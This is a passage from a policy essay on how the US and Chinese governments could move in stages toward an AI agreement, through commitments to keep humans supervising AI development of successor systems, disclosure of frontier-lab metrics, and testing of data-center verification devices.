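The two governments could start with something between silence and a complete treaty. Kennedy's 1963 offer on atmospheric nuclear tests led quickly to a treaty. For AI, each government could begin by stating that it would not let AI systems develop their successors without human supervision. Neither side could verify this at first, but the commitment is simpler than a limit measured in FLOP, and it would give the governments something definite to discuss through the planned dialogue and incident channel.

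The next step could be disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. If Chinese laboratories published comparable figures, each government would have a baseline for judging later changes. But disclosure can also help competitors. When OpenAI released its loss figures, Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

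Meanwhile, engineers from both countries could test verification devices on a few data centers that did no military work. If the devices worked, the governments could sign a short treaty on Finke's model, with a limit on the largest training projects and a schedule for revising it. Scher and colleagues also describe how to reach their much stricter agreement in stages.

Starting informally could still make a later treaty harder to get. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips may spread and their supply chain may become less concentrated, which would weaken the best means of verification. The leading state may also be content to stay at the first stage, especially if its intelligence agencies are better than its rival's. The governments could reduce this risk by announcing a date for each stage at the start, though a leader who wanted an unwritten arrangement to avoid admitting restraint would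 be the least likely to agree to public dates.
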